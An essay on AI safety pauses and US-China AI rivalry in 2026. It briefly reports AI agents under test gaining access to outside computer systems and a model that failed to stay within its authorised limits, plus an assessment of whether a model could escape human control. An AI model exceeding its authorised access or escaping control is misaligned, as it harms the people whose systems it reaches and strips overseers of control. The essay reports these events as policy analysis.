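Two leading AI developers paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, when competition was at its most intense, after AI agents under test had gained access to outside computer systems. Rivalry therefore does not always override safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which resumed on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had weakened its written promise to pause six months earlier but still paused, so a company's policy is an unreliable guide to what it will do.

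OpenAI went further in September. The Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A company loses more by giving up a release than by delaying a training run, because customers can go to a competitor the same day. The shelved release is the best evidence that a company in a race will still act on a bad test result.

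OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August. In mid-September, Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, told the Global Times that "no company will actually slow down". The August slowdowns contradict him, but he was closer to the truth about lasting restraint, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting its largest training run.

The companies paused after something had gone wrong, and it is hard to know whether they would have tested more carefully beforehand without rivals. They also had reasons to pause besides public safety. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that employees of both companies worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely, and suggests that investors won't profit from products too dangerous to sell.

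### What China requires of its own companies

The argument that American rules would only help China is weaker if China restrains its own developers. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their systems with the government. These rules are binding, but they mostly control political content, so a model can satisfy them and still be good at hacking.

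Chinese officials have since turned their attention to the dangers that worry American researchers. In September 2026 they published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document that adds loss of human control to its list of risks. The framework is not a law, but officials have announced plans for legislation covering AI systems from development to retirement.

Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. Several large Chinese companies then did more within a few weeks:

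- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with frontier risk evaluations by outsiders.
- DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and released it in stages.
- Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed.

Moonshot's decision is the most striking, because it made a product less capable in an area where Chinese models already trailed American ones. Publishing a report is a smaller step. A few weeks of activity can't show whether the activity will last, but Thorbecke thinks it might, because the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate machines that threaten its control. If Thorbecke is right, Chinese companies could become more careful for domestic reasons, whatever American companies do.

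### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments discussed AI safety throughout the autumn. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their negotiating teams discussed AI as well as trade on 21 September. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed later that week to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

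The warning channel could matter a great deal if one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, because the victim might mistake the break-in for an attack. The channel was still not working by mid-November. Senior officials were relying on direct contact with each other, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

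Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would first have to decide which actions are major. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing.

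Military planners are moving towards more automation. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits. The CPSR critics had the same fear in 1984. A promise to keep a human involved doesn't resolve it if the human has no time to think.

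Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and a Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed groups of countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, thought Trump was willing to talk partly because he felt sure America was ahead. His explanation fits the simple race model, in which a leader that believes its lead is large can be more cautious. It also suggests that exaggerating Chinese progress could make such talks harder.

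Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It described the meetings as becoming routine. That may be the autumn's most useful result, since neither side has yet accepted a verifiable limit.

### Would China overtake a slower America?

Johnson's claim that a moratorium would make America lose its edge assumes that Chinese companies would keep going at the same speed. ChinaTalk questioned this assumption in a December 2026 analysis. Like the Institute for Progress, it estimated that Chinese models would be about twice as far behind without American advances to follow.

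The author calls this "drafting", after the way a racing cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Distillation is one form of drafting. Chinese companies also learn which methods have worked elsewhere, and buy training data some months after American companies first used it, when it is much cheaper. If the American companies slowed down, the Chinese companies would lose some of these advantages.

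**Delaying releases.** Suppose American companies keep training at full speed but hold every new model for six extra months of testing. Suppose also that Chinese companies are 7 months behind and would be 13.5 months behind without drafting, so drafting shortens their lag by 6.5 months. If each month of delay reduces that benefit by a month, drafting shortens the lag by only half a month, and Chinese companies fall 13 months behind the best model inside an American laboratory. The true lead has almost doubled, but customers still see a 7-month gap because the American models on sale are six months older than the best internal one. The example is simplified, but it shows how a delay could slow both countries.

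**Limiting computing power.** According to the analysis, limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to do AI research, would probably reduce the American lead without eliminating it. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which alone would predict a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. By this rough arithmetic, giving up half their computing power would shorten the American companies' lead by about three months, and giving up three-quarters would shorten it by about six and a half.

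A permanent limit could let China catch up. If American computing power stayed fixed while China's doubled every year, the United States would lose its sixteenfold advantage in four years. People who say that China would overtake the United States are therefore right about some slowdowns, and those proposing one need to say how long it would last and what would end it.

The analysis also mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of their models' reasoning from users, which could weaken its argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. If these defences last, Chinese companies will fall further behind, which gives American companies more room to slow down. But the Chinese companies would also depend less on new American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them.

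Anthropic itself expects people to get around the defences, and the defences don't hide everything. When a model writes software, a customer can still see the code and the steps the model took, and can test the code. Anthropic says that a campaign it attributes to Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. The skills these tasks require are also the ones that matter most for hacking and for automating AI research.

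Critics of a slowdown also argue that Chinese engineers, short of chips, have learned to use computing power more efficiently. The author replies that companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and that efficient methods invented in China soon spread to America. The critics also point to AI that speeds up AI research. The estimates of China's lag come from years when people did most of that research. If American companies stopped using AI for it and Chinese companies didn't, the Chinese could catch up much faster than in the past, and nobody has data on how much faster.

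Ma Jihua thinks American decisions won't hold back China's progress. The best test would be a long American slowdown during which researchers kept measuring the lag. The pauses of 2026 were too short to provide this test and covered only some companies.
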